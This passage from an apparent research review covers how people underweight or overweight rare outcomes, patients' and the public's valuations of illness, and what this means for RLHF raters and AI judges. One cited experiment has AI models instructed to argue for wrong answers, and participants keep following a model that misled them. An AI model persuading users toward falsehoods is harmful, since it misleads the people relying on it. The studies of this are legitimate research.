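| 90% chance of losing 40, otherwise nothing | losing 36 | not extreme (0) | 6.7% |

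In every row, most people chose as if the rare result wouldn't happen. This tendency was weaker when the rare result was extreme, by 12 percentage points where people gambled and by 18 where they played safe. Memory for extremes therefore reduced the underweighting but fell far short of cancelling it.

These percentages come from the second half of the experiment, after people had seen the rare result several times, so they hadn't simply missed it. The third row also resolves a doubt about earlier experiments, that samplers might take probabilities at face value but value large amounts less than in proportion to their size. Such people would have taken the sure 36 points, but 91% of choices went to the gamble.

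Mason and colleagues reproduced the general pattern with a simple model in which a person recalls three past results at random and picks the option with the better average. Three recalled results will miss an outcome that occurs 10% of the time in 73% of cases. To make the model respond to extremes as people did, they had to raise the chance of recalling an extreme result by 5%. This is good evidence that people can underweight a rare loss they know about, at least when they choose repeatedly and lose only points. A game with doors can't show whether the chance of recalling a death or a bankruptcy would rise by only the same modest amount.

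### What writing an outcome down does

The explanations so far concern people who learn from experience, but the gap could also come from people who read descriptions. They may give an outcome extra weight because it is written down, which Hertwig and Wulff call the mere-presentation effect. They cite an experiment in which people who imagined events such as committing a robbery and getting arrested later judged those events more likely. Detail adds to the effect. People estimate a higher total risk from secondhand smoke when a warning lists asthma attacks, heart disease and lung cancer separately than when it says that smoke damages health, although the general warning covers them all.

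In the Nottingham experiment, people who read percentages and people who saw the whole deck with a record had almost identical weighting curves. It therefore seems to matter little whether the odds are shown as a number or as a row of cards. But both groups knew the possible prizes, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of becoming aware of an outcome. For a free sampler who has drawn seven zeros, the whole difference between sampling and reading a description is that the description would have told them the loss exists.

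Readers' overweighting may not have much to do with risk. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked people to value payments that were laid out like lotteries but involved no chance. For example, if 10 of 100 boxes hold $25 and the rest are empty, a payment equal to the average of all 100 is worth exactly $2.50. People misjudged such payments in much the same way as they misjudge lotteries, often just as strongly, and those who made larger errors on the riskless payments also made larger errors on real lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake people make when combining several numbers.

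If that is right, the readers' side of the gap is partly an arithmetic problem, and drawing outcomes one at a time could help because it removes the need to multiply. Other economists have criticized both the experiment and the conclusion. Oprea's tasks also compared lotteries with riskless payments, not reading with sampling, so the results can explain why readers overweight a small chance, but they don't show how much of the gap would vanish if readers were better at arithmetic.

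### When experience makes people more cautious

In some experiments the gap reverses. Glöckner and colleagues (2016) found that people who sampled outcomes overweighted rare ones even more than people who read descriptions did. Aydogan and Gao connect this with ambiguity, the economists' term for not knowing the odds for sure. A sampler who has seen a loss twice in 20 draws can't tell whether the true rate is 10%, 3% or 25%. When the odds are uncertain like this, people often treat high and low probabilities as closer to the middle, which gives rare outcomes more weight.

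Ambiguity therefore works against sampling error. Someone who has drawn the loss once or twice, and can't be sure how often it will return, may well give it more weight than someone who read a description of the gamble, though a person who has never drawn the loss has nothing to overweight. This could be why studies of the gap disagree so much, but they also differ in their gambles, sampling rules and measures.

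A single bad experience can have a stronger effect outside the laboratory. Hertwig and Wulff describe the hot-stove effect, named after a cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids every stove. The cat stays afraid because it never finds out that most stoves are cold. People who lived through the Great Depression took fewer financial risks afterward. Young drivers who had a severe collision made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns for at least two months. Their risky driving increased again in the third month but stayed below its earlier level. Unlike the cat, drivers have to keep driving, so they soon experience safe trips.

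Whether experience makes a person bolder or more careful depends heavily on whether the rare outcome has happened to them, and how recently, so a group average hides differences between people. If 1 user in 1,000 comes to serious harm from a chatbot's advice, experience could leave that user unwilling to ask again and the other 999 a little too trusting.

### Warnings that arrive after safe experience

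Outside experiments, people often have both a description and some experience. When the two conflict, they tend to follow their experience. Hertwig and Wulff cite an analysis of 14 well-known quirks in how people choose from descriptions. Most of these quirks disappeared or reversed after a few choices with feedback, even though people could still see the complete description.

People give a warning more weight when it comes before their first choice than when it comes after a run of safe results. Nearly 800,000 people live in the danger zone around Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944, despite volcanologists' warnings and offers of money to move. An early warning also makes later choices safer, because the cautious option becomes a habit. Warnings have less influence when the task, and with it the description, is complicated.

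Hertwig and Wulff also give the example of syphilis, which had 10.8 cases per 100,000 people in the United States in 2018. Assuming, for simplicity, that one contact with an infected person is enough to catch it, someone would need to have unprotected sex with 6,418 people to reach a 50% chance of infection. Nearly everyone who ignores the warning will therefore find that nothing happens. A person with 20 partners has a 99.8% chance of staying free of the disease, so 20 safe encounters are what an accurate warning would lead them to expect. People who then dismiss the warning are concluding from far too little evidence that the disease is rarer than they were told.

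A description may have little effect even when it doesn't contradict experience. In *Adaptation Through Experience or Description*, Frydman and Jin (2025) tested the theory that the mind perceives most finely the values it expects to meet most often. They told a randomly chosen group of participants in advance which values to expect. People's behavior followed the theory, but the advance information made no detectable difference, which fits the idea that experience quickly displaces what people have read. The experiment didn't involve warnings about harm, so it supports the findings on warnings only indirectly.

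The order in which people learn things is easy to change. These results favor telling raters the rate of a rare harm before they see any sample outcomes, rather than after they have seen a dozen harmless ones.

### Raters with neither odds nor outcomes

Most raters of written answers have no stated odds and see no outcomes. Hertwig and Wulff call research on the gap "mute" about this situation, and write that people in it have to rely on analogies, simple rules and what they know from elsewhere. But Hertwig and Wulff are thinking of cases such as the first weeks of a new disease, when nobody has the numbers. A rater's ignorance is milder, because statistics on headaches, for example, exist even though the rater doesn't have them at hand. Applying their account to raters therefore requires inference.

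Explanations that depend on a stated probability mostly don't apply to a rater, who can't overweight a figure of 1 in 1,000, or multiply it wrongly, without having looked it up. Sampling error in the laboratory sense doesn't apply either, because the rater draws no outcomes. But the headaches a rater has had or known about in other people are a sample. For most raters, that sample includes no brain haemorrhage, so they would tend to prefer the reassuring answer, for the same reason as the person who has drawn seven zeros.

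Memory for extremes has the opposite effect. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue that improbable disasters such as terrorist attacks come to mind easily because people have little time to think and are right to use it on the possibilities that matter most. A rater who has a minute for each comparison and doesn't know the odds might think of the haemorrhage first, from a news story or a television drama, and greatly overestimate its likelihood. The laboratory results don't show which effect is stronger. That probably depends on the harm, since some dangers are famous and others, such as a slow interaction between two common drugs, are rarely in the news.

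The effect of writing an outcome down seems the most likely of all to reach raters, because they read the answers. In the headache example, only the answer with the warning signs describes the danger. A rater who has just read about sudden severe pain and a stiff neck may mark down the reassuring answer for leaving them out. A rater who reads only the reassuring answer, or scores it before reading the other, may notice nothing missing. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT scored each output before moving on to the next. A list of five specific warning signs would presumably also make the danger seem more likely than a line about seeing a doctor if things get worse. The weight raters give a rare harm would then depend partly on how the model happened to word its answers, and training changes that wording.

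## Do people who read about an outcome misjudge how good or bad it is to live with?

People who read about an illness often misjudge how bad it is to live with. Healthy people expect lasting physical conditions to make them much unhappier than patients with those conditions are, though they seem to underestimate how unhappy anxiety and depression would make them. The measured size of the error depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

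A rater who misjudges how bad a harm is can be as far off as one who misjudges how likely it is, because the expected harm is the product of the two. In the headache example, missing a dangerous case was 10,000 times as bad as the worry that the warning signs cause. A rater who thinks it is only 500 times as bad will pick the reassuring answer, even if they know that 1 person in 1,000 is in danger and weight that probability correctly.

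### Putting a number on an illness

Health economists have long experience with judgments of this kind, because health services have to compare treatments for very different conditions. They measure outcomes in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply years of life by a value for the person's health that somebody has to judge. A value of 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead, so ten years at 0.7 make 7 QALYs.

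The simplest way to rate a health condition is to mark how good or bad it is on a line, called a visual analogue scale. In *Health utilities and willingness to pay in adult patients with coeliac disease*, a Hungarian study, the line ran from the worst health people could imagine (0) to the best (100). The study also used a time trade-off, in which people imagined living with a condition for ten years and then dying, and said how many of those years they would give up to spend the rest in full health. The value is 1 minus the share of years given up, so someone who would give up three of the ten years values the condition at 0.7.

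In a standard gamble, people imagine a treatment that will either cure them or kill them, and they state the highest risk of death they would accept, rather than the number of years they would give up. If that risk is 10%, the condition is worth 0.9 to them.

### Patients and the public

*Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) combined 30 studies in which patients and other people valued the same conditions. Peeters first published the analysis with Anne Stiggelbout in 2010. Patients gave slightly higher values, by 0.05 with the time trade-off (six months out of ten years) and by 0.04 with the visual scale. There was no reliable difference with the standard gamble.

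The gap is larger than these averages when patients value their own health. In most of the studies, patients valued a written description, just as the public did, and the difference in the 22 time trade-off comparisons of this type was only 0.02. In the three where patients valued their own health, it was 0.24, or nearly two and a half years out of ten. This suggests that the gap depends on whether patients are judging their own lives or a written description. But three comparisons are very few, and Peeters warns against drawing practical conclusions from them. Patients may also value their own condition more highly simply because it is theirs, as people do with things they own.

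Other researchers doubt that there is much of a gap. An earlier meta-analysis found none, and *The EORTC QLU-C10D discrete choice experiment for cancer patients* says there is still no consensus, citing the conflict between the two meta-analyses. In *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?* (2011), Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues had patients and healthy people judge 17 described conditions. The two groups barely differed when they ranked the conditions or marked them on a scale, but differed a lot on the time trade-off. Krabbe and colleagues attribute most of the usual gap to the method used.

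### A week with a pager

In all these methods, people judge a condition as a whole. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, instead measured how people felt from hour to hour. They recruited 49 patients with kidney failure who needed a machine to filter their blood three times a week, for about three hours each time. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For seven days, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments, about once every 90 minutes for most of them, and recorded their mood just before each beep. At the end, everyone read a description of life on dialysis and estimated how much of their time they would spend in each mood if they lived that life.

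| Average mood, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant) | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Remembered at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for a life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The measured difference of 0.13 could easily be due to chance. Healthy people, who put their own typical week at 0.67, expected dialysis to lower their mood by 1.05, about eight times the measured difference. Even if the true difference were around 0.3, the top of the margin of error, they would have overestimated it more than threefold. They expected life on dialysis to be unpleasant on average, but it was pleasant for the patients.

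Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and the unhappiest may have been more likely to decline. Riis and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to most of those who declined, and these patients' average mood was 0.74.

The last row of the table shows that the patients thought they would have been much happier without kidney disease, even happier than the healthy people were. By their estimates, dialysis had lowered their mood by about half a point, roughly four times the measured difference. So they knew from living with the condition how they felt, but they overestimated how much of it was due to the condition. A developer who asked them how badly kidney failure had harmed them would still get an exaggerated answer, at least about mood. People also care about achievement, independence and meaning, which a question about mood doesn't measure.

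### Focusing, adaptation and shifting scales

One explanation is that people who imagine an illness think only about what it would change. Dialysis takes about nine hours a week, but a person reading about it doesn't think about the other 159 hours, when patients still have meals, see friends and watch television. Psychologists call this the focusing illusion.

People also fail to foresee that they will adapt. They imagine the first weeks and assume the following years will feel the same, though patients learn new skills, find new activities and change what they want. A cyclist who becomes paraplegic may take up wheelchair sport. All the patients in the dialysis study had been in treatment for at least three months, and on average for more than three years.

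Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson compared the two explanations in 2005 by giving people exercises designed to correct one mistake or the other. *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) summarizes the results: exercises against focusing had little effect, while those that drew attention to adaptation reduced the error. People don't always adapt, though. *Happily Hopeless*, by Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, followed people for six months after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Patients with a permanent colostomy adapted to it, but those who might have theirs reversed did not. Someone reading descriptions of the two conditions would presumably judge the permanent one to be worse.

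A third possibility is that patients use the scale differently, so there is no mistake. Someone who has been very ill may call a day "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but they doubted it because other research found a larger gap between patients and outsiders when the points on the scale had clear definitions.

People don't exaggerate every misfortune. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and artifact*, questioned whether people generally overestimate their future feelings as much as psychologists had thought, and people sometimes underestimate them. Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, report that the British public overestimated how much trouble with walking and washing affects people's lives, and underestimated the effects of anxiety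 and depression. When Powell and colleagues put these differences to focus groups, participants said that mental illness was harder to imagine because it is hidden and people talk about it less. Participants also disagreed about what the descriptions meant. In one group, one person took "moderately anxious" to mean very anxious, and another thought it meant not that anxious.

### Asking someone who has been there

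If imagination is the problem, people could instead ask someone who has had the experience. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues tested this with speed dates in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). Women predicted how much they would enjoy five minutes with a man, using either his photo and profile or a single rating from another woman who had already met him. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, using the other woman's rating halved the error of their predictions. Yet 75% of the women believed that the profile would have helped them more.

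In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly place them in one of three personality types. Half read descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each result. The other half learned only how another student had felt about getting the least flattering type. All of them then got that type, and the predictions based on the other student's reaction were off by 63% less than those based on the descriptions.

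Both experiments withheld the description from people who got the report, which would be hard to do with a real illness. Walsh and Ayton therefore tested the description and the report together. They asked 591 people, nearly all of them students, to imagine a new diagnosis and predict their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Ten people who had kidney disease had rated their own happiness at 6.5 on average.

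- People who read a description of kidney disease and dialysis predicted 3.83.
- People who read the description and also learned about the 6.5 predicted 4.36.
- People who learned about the 6.5 but heard only that they had "a medical condition" predicted 5.69.

If 6.5 is the right answer, the report alone closed about 70% of the gap, but only 20% when people also had the description. Walsh and Ayton couldn't observe how happy the students would be with kidney disease, so they used patients' average happiness instead. The students may have found 6.5 hard to believe, because they rated their own current happiness at only 6.8. But the description still weakened the effect of the report in a later experiment with an invented disease, which nobody could have had preconceptions about. It made no difference whether the report came from 10 patients or 1,000.

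A rater who reads an alarming account of a side effect, and then a line saying most people who have it are doing fine, will probably base their judgment mainly on the alarming account.

### Whose values should count

Health services have had to decide whether to use patients' values for health conditions or the public's. In England and Wales, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends the public's values, which are based on descriptions of the conditions. The Dutch Health Care Institute does too, according to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, a study of people with back pain. Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers values from people who have the condition.

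Whether a health service uses patients' ratings or healthy people's affects who gets treated. In a 1978 study that Riis and colleagues cite, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, and healthy people guessed 0.39. Ten years in full health instead of on dialysis would be a gain of 6.1 QALYs by the healthy people's figure and 4.4 by the patients'. Keeping someone alive on dialysis for ten years would be worth 3.9 QALYs by the healthy people's figure and 5.6 by the patients'. A health service that used the healthy people's figure would therefore put more value on preventing or curing kidney failure, and less on keeping people with kidney failure alive, than one that used the patients' figure.

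The usual argument for using the public's judgments rather than patients' is that the public pays for health care. *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* explains that the EuroQol Group, which developed the most common questionnaire for describing health, takes this view. Taxpayers are in effect buying insurance, so what matters is how they see the risk beforehand. Adapting to poor health may also distort patients' judgment. Philosophers use the example of a slave who has become content with slavery, which doesn't show that slavery is acceptable. A patient who has lowered their expectations, or forgotten what full health was like, may report a good life and still have lost a great deal.

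The argument for asking patients is that they know what the condition is like, including any adaptation to it. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed 82 articles on the dispute and favored asking patients, with reservations. They consider many of the arguments for asking the public irrelevant, because paying for health care may give people a right to decide how to spend the money without making them any better at judging what an illness is like. They are also unconvinced by the objection that patients would exaggerate their suffering to get more money for treatment, since patients tend to rate their health higher than outsiders do, which makes curing them look less worthwhile.

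The slave example is the best reply to Helgesson and colleagues, because it concerns how bad a condition is, not who pays for treating it.

The members of the public in Powell's focus groups mostly agreed with the patients. They were surprised that health services relied on people like themselves, and one compared it to asking people who have never driven a Porsche what it is like to drive one. Some suggested combining the groups' views, for example by giving half the weight to the public and a quarter each to patients and to carers or relatives.

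RLHF combines two questions that Helgesson and colleagues want to keep separate. A rater's label is evidence of which answer is better for the user, and it also gives the rater a say in how the model behaves. A developer could reasonably want a broad public to have that say and still prefer to learn from patients how bad it is to live with a colostomy.

### Choices with nothing at stake

Reading about a situation can also change what people think they would do in it. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. They could pay up to £1 each time to weaken or cancel the shock, and could keep whatever was left, multiplied by a random number of up to ten. They met the volunteer, felt a mild shock, and watched the volunteer's hand on video after each choice.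 The volunteer was an actor and the video was a recording. They kept £12.52 on average, and everyone kept something.

Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and, on average, said they would keep £1.53. When FeldmanHall and colleagues asked 88 others to guess how real and imagined choices would differ, 74% expected people to be kinder when the shocks were real.

The contrast is partly due to how the question was asked. The written version asked whether people would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it, so someone who wanted to pay to stop only half the shocks had no obvious way to say so. The published average and spread are what one would get if two people kept everything and 24 kept nothing. But the format can't explain all of the contrast. Two further groups made all 20 choices with imaginary money and shocks, and the group that had met the volunteer and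 felt the mild shock kept more than the group that hadn't. The choices of the group that had done so were no different from those of people who chose with real money and real shocks.

Oddly, meeting the victim made people less generous. FeldmanHall and colleagues think a bare description gives people little to guide them except the rule against hurting others, while a fuller situation makes the money more tempting. The sample shock may also have mattered. People rated its pain 3.25 out of 10, which could be milder than they had imagined when they read "painful electric shocks", though the strongest shocks were worse than the sample.

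*Of Mice, and Men, and Trolleys* (Roets, Bostyn and Sevenhant, 2018) found a similar difference in 208 people's choices about giving (fake) shocks to mice. People were more likely to stick to a rule against causing harm when the choice was hypothetical, and their hypothetical answers didn't predict their real choices.

These experiments show that people who read about a dilemma are poor guides to what people do in it, but not that the readers are wrong about what people should do. A developer may well prefer a model that learns from the 24 people who would have given up all the money.

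### Raters and the severity of harm

A rater who reads that an answer could leave someone on dialysis would probably make the same mistake as the healthy people in the dialysis study. This mistake would matter most when the advice involves accepting a lasting condition to avoid something else. Riis and colleagues give the example of a person with a bowel disease who refuses a colostomy because they overestimate how miserable it would make them. A rater with the same fear would mark down an answer that recommended the operation. Raters would instead underestimate how bad anxiety and depression are to live with, and might be too forgiving of an answer that left someone anxious for months.

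Raters have an easier task than people who fill in time trade-offs, because they only have to say which answer is better. If patients and the public rank conditions in the same order, as Krabbe and colleagues found, a rater can exaggerate how bad every illness is and still choose correctly between an answer that risks a worse illness and one that risks a milder one. Exaggeration can lead to the wrong choice when the two answers involve different kinds of harm, as in the headache example, where one answer carries a small risk of disability and the other causes everybody a little worry.

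Much of the health research doesn't apply to the worst harms. People can't adapt to death or report on what it is like. We also can't learn much from studies of chronic illness about losing one's savings, or about a few days of severe pain that end before adaptation could help. Raters also judge outcomes for strangers, and it isn't clear whether that makes them more pessimistic. Walsh and Ayton found that people who imagined someone close to them having kidney disease predicted less happiness than people who imagined having it themselves. In their earlier research, though, people thought illness would affect their own happiness more.

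Experts may misjudge outcomes less. In Peeters's analysis, the professionals and relatives who used the visual scale gave about the same values as patients, while the general public gave lower ones. This finding rests on six comparisons, but it makes sense, since a kidney nurse has seen patients in their third year of dialysis and most raters have only read about the first day.

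## Do raters and AI judges misjudge rare or unseen consequences?

No published experiment appears to have compared how raters or AI judges assess the same AI outcomes when they read the odds and when they see cases one at a time. Researchers have shown raters simulated consequences of AI advice, but without a matching group that read the odds. The nearest evidence comes from people who took advice from AI models, raters who scored similar content more than once, and AI models that chose between gambles. It suggests that people learn little about an AI model's reliability from its answers alone, and that many AI models choose differently when they see past outcomes instead of odds. But among the outcomes that these experiments gave a probability, the rarest had a 10% chance, which is 100 times as common as the dangerous headache.

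### Advice with and without the right answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people 30 questions with two possible answers each, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. The model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation tested how far people still followed its advice.

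In the third of the four experiments, the last question was the one that each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Half the participants had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation, and the other half had learned nothing. These are the shares who gave up their correct answer after a conversation:

| | The model had been right four times | The model had been wrong four times |
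|---|---|---|
| People who learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| People who did not | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. People who never learned the right answers were about as likely to follow a model that had misled them four times as one that had been right four times. An earlier experiment, in which people were unsure about the last question, showed this even more clearly. Without feedback, 90% of people adopted the answer of the model that had been right and 89% that of the model that had been wrong.

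Most raters are in the same position as the people in the bottom row. Some can look things up, as NVIDIA's could, which gives them part of what the other group had. But raters can confirm a fact with a search engine much more easily than they can find out what will happen to the person who asked.

In the top row, 67% of people who had seen the model proved right four times then let it talk them out of a correct answer they had held with about 95% confidence. Only 38% did so among people who had talked to the same accurate model without learning that it was accurate. At these group sizes, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback helped people recognize an unreliable model, but it also made them more vulnerable to an accurate model's first mistake. Users encounter a rare harm in the same situation, after a run of answers that turned out well.

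Jones and colleagues instead stress that trust in AI models starts high and falls when people see errors, rather than building up from nothing. In their fourth experiment, AI advisors persuaded people in 83% of first conversations where the two disagreed, compared with 50% for human advisors. A rate of 83% leaves little room for a good record to raise it. However, a looser comparison in the same experiment did find a rise from 74% to 90% for AI advisors with a perfect record, so both readings may be partly right.

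People sometimes noticed more than their choices showed. In the second experiment, where nobody learned the right answers, participants followed the misleading and accurate models equally but estimated that the misleading one had been wrong more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). In the first experiment, even with feedback, people adopted the misleading model's answer 61% of the time in the last conversation, then rated it as unreliable in a survey straight afterwards. These results resemble the earlier finding that people overestimate how often a rare loss happens and still choose as if it happened less often than it did. Developers therefore have some reason to ask raters how likely an answer is to be wrong, as well as which answer they prefer. The evidence is thin, though, because in the third experiment people's estimates of error matched the model's record only when they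 had feedback.

These experiments included no model that was rarely wrong. If an assistant errs once in 20 answers, four conversations with full feedback would reveal no error 81% of the time. If it gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers, four conversations would reveal none 99.6% of the time, so people would mostly learn from the feedback that the assistant is safe. The participants also had nothing at stake, and they learned whether an answer was correct, which is simpler than learning what happened after someone acted on it.

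Other experiments have changed what people know about an AI model's errors, either through description or through something closer to experience. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people trying to spot lies relied less on an AI advisor when they read that its accuracy was lower than they had assumed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who saw an AI tool make more errors used it less, and it made no significant difference whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks. Both forms of information affected reliance, but the experiments used different tasks and AI tools, so they can't show which form has more effect.

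Paid annotators may also be slower to learn than these results suggest. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) had people check tables of emissions figures that an AI model had already filled in, a task with right and wrong answers where the errors could be found. The accuracy of the first three screens made no difference to how they treated the next seven, but people who liked AI more left more of its mistakes in place.

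### The driver a rater imagines

A rater comparing two courses of action also has to assume something about who will carry them out. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road away from it. A rater sees a clip of the car driving neatly along the cliff and arriving sooner. The cliff road is better if the trained car will always drive that well. But if it will sometimes swerve, a label favoring the cliff road trains it to take a route it can't drive safely.

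A rater's judgment can depend heavily on the assumed chance of a fall. Suppose the cliff road saves 10 minutes and a fall is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. The cliff road is then worth taking only if the chance of a fall is below 1%. A rater who assumes a chance of 0.1% thinks the cliff road is 9 minutes better on average. If the true chance is 5%, it is 40 minutes worse.

Dandekar and colleagues put the rater's assumption into the usual formula for preferences. For a comparison of two single actions, it becomes:

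P(cliff road preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(A_cliff − A_safe)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with two changes. A is how much better an action is than the driver's usual behavior, calculated for the driver the rater imagines, not the real one. α measures how reliably the rater picks the action they think is better. Two raters with the same values, who agree about how bad a fall would be, can therefore give opposite labels because one imagines a better driver.

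They also prove that if a rater misjudges the value of one action by an amount δ, the trained agent's expected total reward falls by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is a number just below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 100 times the rater's error. The proof covers an idealized case in which raters never make accidental errors and the agent obeys every label. The limit also offers little reassurance about rare disasters, because δ grows with the size of the harm. If a rater misjudges the chance of losing 1,000,000 points by 1 in 1,000, δ is 1,000 points.

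Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid of 49 squares toward a goal, past two squares that stood for a cliff. The agent took a random step a fixed share of the time, and the training labels came from simulated raters who made their own assumption about that share. When half the steps were random, agents trained on labels from raters who knew this earned an average return of −7.36. Agents trained on labels from raters who assumed perfect control averaged −8.45, because they learned to walk beside the cliff. With 10% random steps, however, raters who wrongly assumed perfect control produced the better agent (3.11 against 1.47). An accurate picture of the agent therefore usually helps when it often moves at random, but the simulation doesn't support a general rule.

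To see whether real people behave like this, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither, and each group had 46 people after quality checks. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crashes favored the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the good-driving group about two times in three. The people who had seen no video didn't differ reliably from either group.

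The effect is small, and the analysis kept only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Still, this is one of the few demonstrations that showing raters an outcome changes how they label other material, since none of the clips they compared contained an accident. But nobody told the raters how often the car crashed, and a single alarming video is as likely to make them too cautious as to correct them. If the car crashed once in 10,000 trips, the group that saw good driving would have seen more typical evidence and might still have given worse labels.

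Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limits or showing them how its latest version behaves. Research on gambles suggests that raters would give rare failures different weight depending on whether they learned of them from a description or from experience, but the experiment tested only the second approach, using a video.

The same question comes up with text. A rater may compare two plans from a coding agent, one that changes a live database directly and one that makes a copy first. The direct plan is quicker and does no harm as long as the agent makes no mistakes. With advice, the user is the one who acts after the answer ends. A rater will find little wrong with the reassuring answer if they picture a sensible user who would see a doctor if the headache got worse, but will want the warning signs in writing if they picture a user who does exactly what the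 chatbot recommends.

### Harm labels made up on the spot

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question the assumption made so far that raters always have a view, even a mistaken one. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion from whatever the question brought to mind. They then looked for the same behavior in two public collections of ratings.

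In one collection, a rater scored an identical exchange, "Hello" and a friendly greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This may not matter much, since it is hard to have a view about a greeting. The inconsistency in the other collection is more worrying. There, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical language. Across three pairs of requests that differed only in wording, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

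Such errors don't seem to be random, so averaging many raters may not cancel them out. Raters who contradicted themselves more than the median gave harm scores about 13 points lower than those who contradicted themselves less. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests.

Part of that link may be arithmetic, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. The stable raters may also be stricter without being more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering raters this way produces a better reward model. These ratings measure how harmful a request seems, which has no true value, so they can't show whether raters gave an unlikely consequence too much or too little weight. They do show that wording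 can change a harm label by far more than a small difference in the odds should.

Rare consequences seem especially likely to produce labels of this kind, because the reason to prefer one answer is easy to miss. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Xing writes the log-odds of a rater's choice (the number that the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a probability) as:

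log-odds = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the difference in value that the rater would see after thinking everything through. The multiplier β is how much attention the rater gives that difference, and η is a pull toward one answer for other reasons, such as its format or tone.

If one answer is better than another by 3 points, 95% of raters pick it when they give its advantage full attention (β = 1) and nothing else sways them. If the advantage is a warning about something that almost never happens, and raters give it a tenth of the attention (β = 0.1), only 57% pick it. A reward model trained on that 57% split will score the two answers as nearly equal. If raters also lean slightly toward the other answer because it is shorter and calmer (η = −0.5), the better answer's share drops to 45%, and the majority label is wrong even though no rater holds a mistaken belief about the danger.

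In Xing's model, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows with 1/β², so with a tenth of the attention, it takes about 100 times as many labels. If η pushes raters toward the worse answer, more labels only confirm the wrong majority. This is a theoretical result, and Xing tested the model on votes on chatbots and judgments of images, not on answers with known risks. But the model fits the rater of the headache answers rather well, and it implies that a 50–50 split among raters is weak evidence that two answers are equally safe.

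*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that even certified mental-health experts disagreed persistently about the safety of AI answers in their own field, because they followed different clinical philosophies. Better instructions can't settle such a dispute, and averaging the experts' scores might produce a position that none of them holds. Experts will think of more possible consequences than laypeople, but two well-trained clinicians could reasonably differ on how much weight to give the unlikely ones, for example when judging suicide risk.

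### Asking raters to think months ahead

The easiest remedy would be to ask raters to imagine what happens next. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When AI Gives Advice* with 161 people who had experience giving advice at work, such as teachers, personnel managers and counselors. Each read two posts from an online forum about self-discipline and four replies to each post, two from forum members and two from AI models (GPT-4o and GPT-5). They first ranked the replies by overall effectiveness, then ranked them again while imagining that the poster followed the advice consistently for the next few months.

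The AI models' lead over the forum members was larger on the second question. Raters had no clear favorite between the two AI models on the first question and leaned toward GPT-4o on the second, though that difference could be due to chance. In a follow-up, 49 raters compared replies that an AI model had edited. Human replies with AI edits came first overall, while GPT-4o's replies with AI edits came first for long-term benefit.

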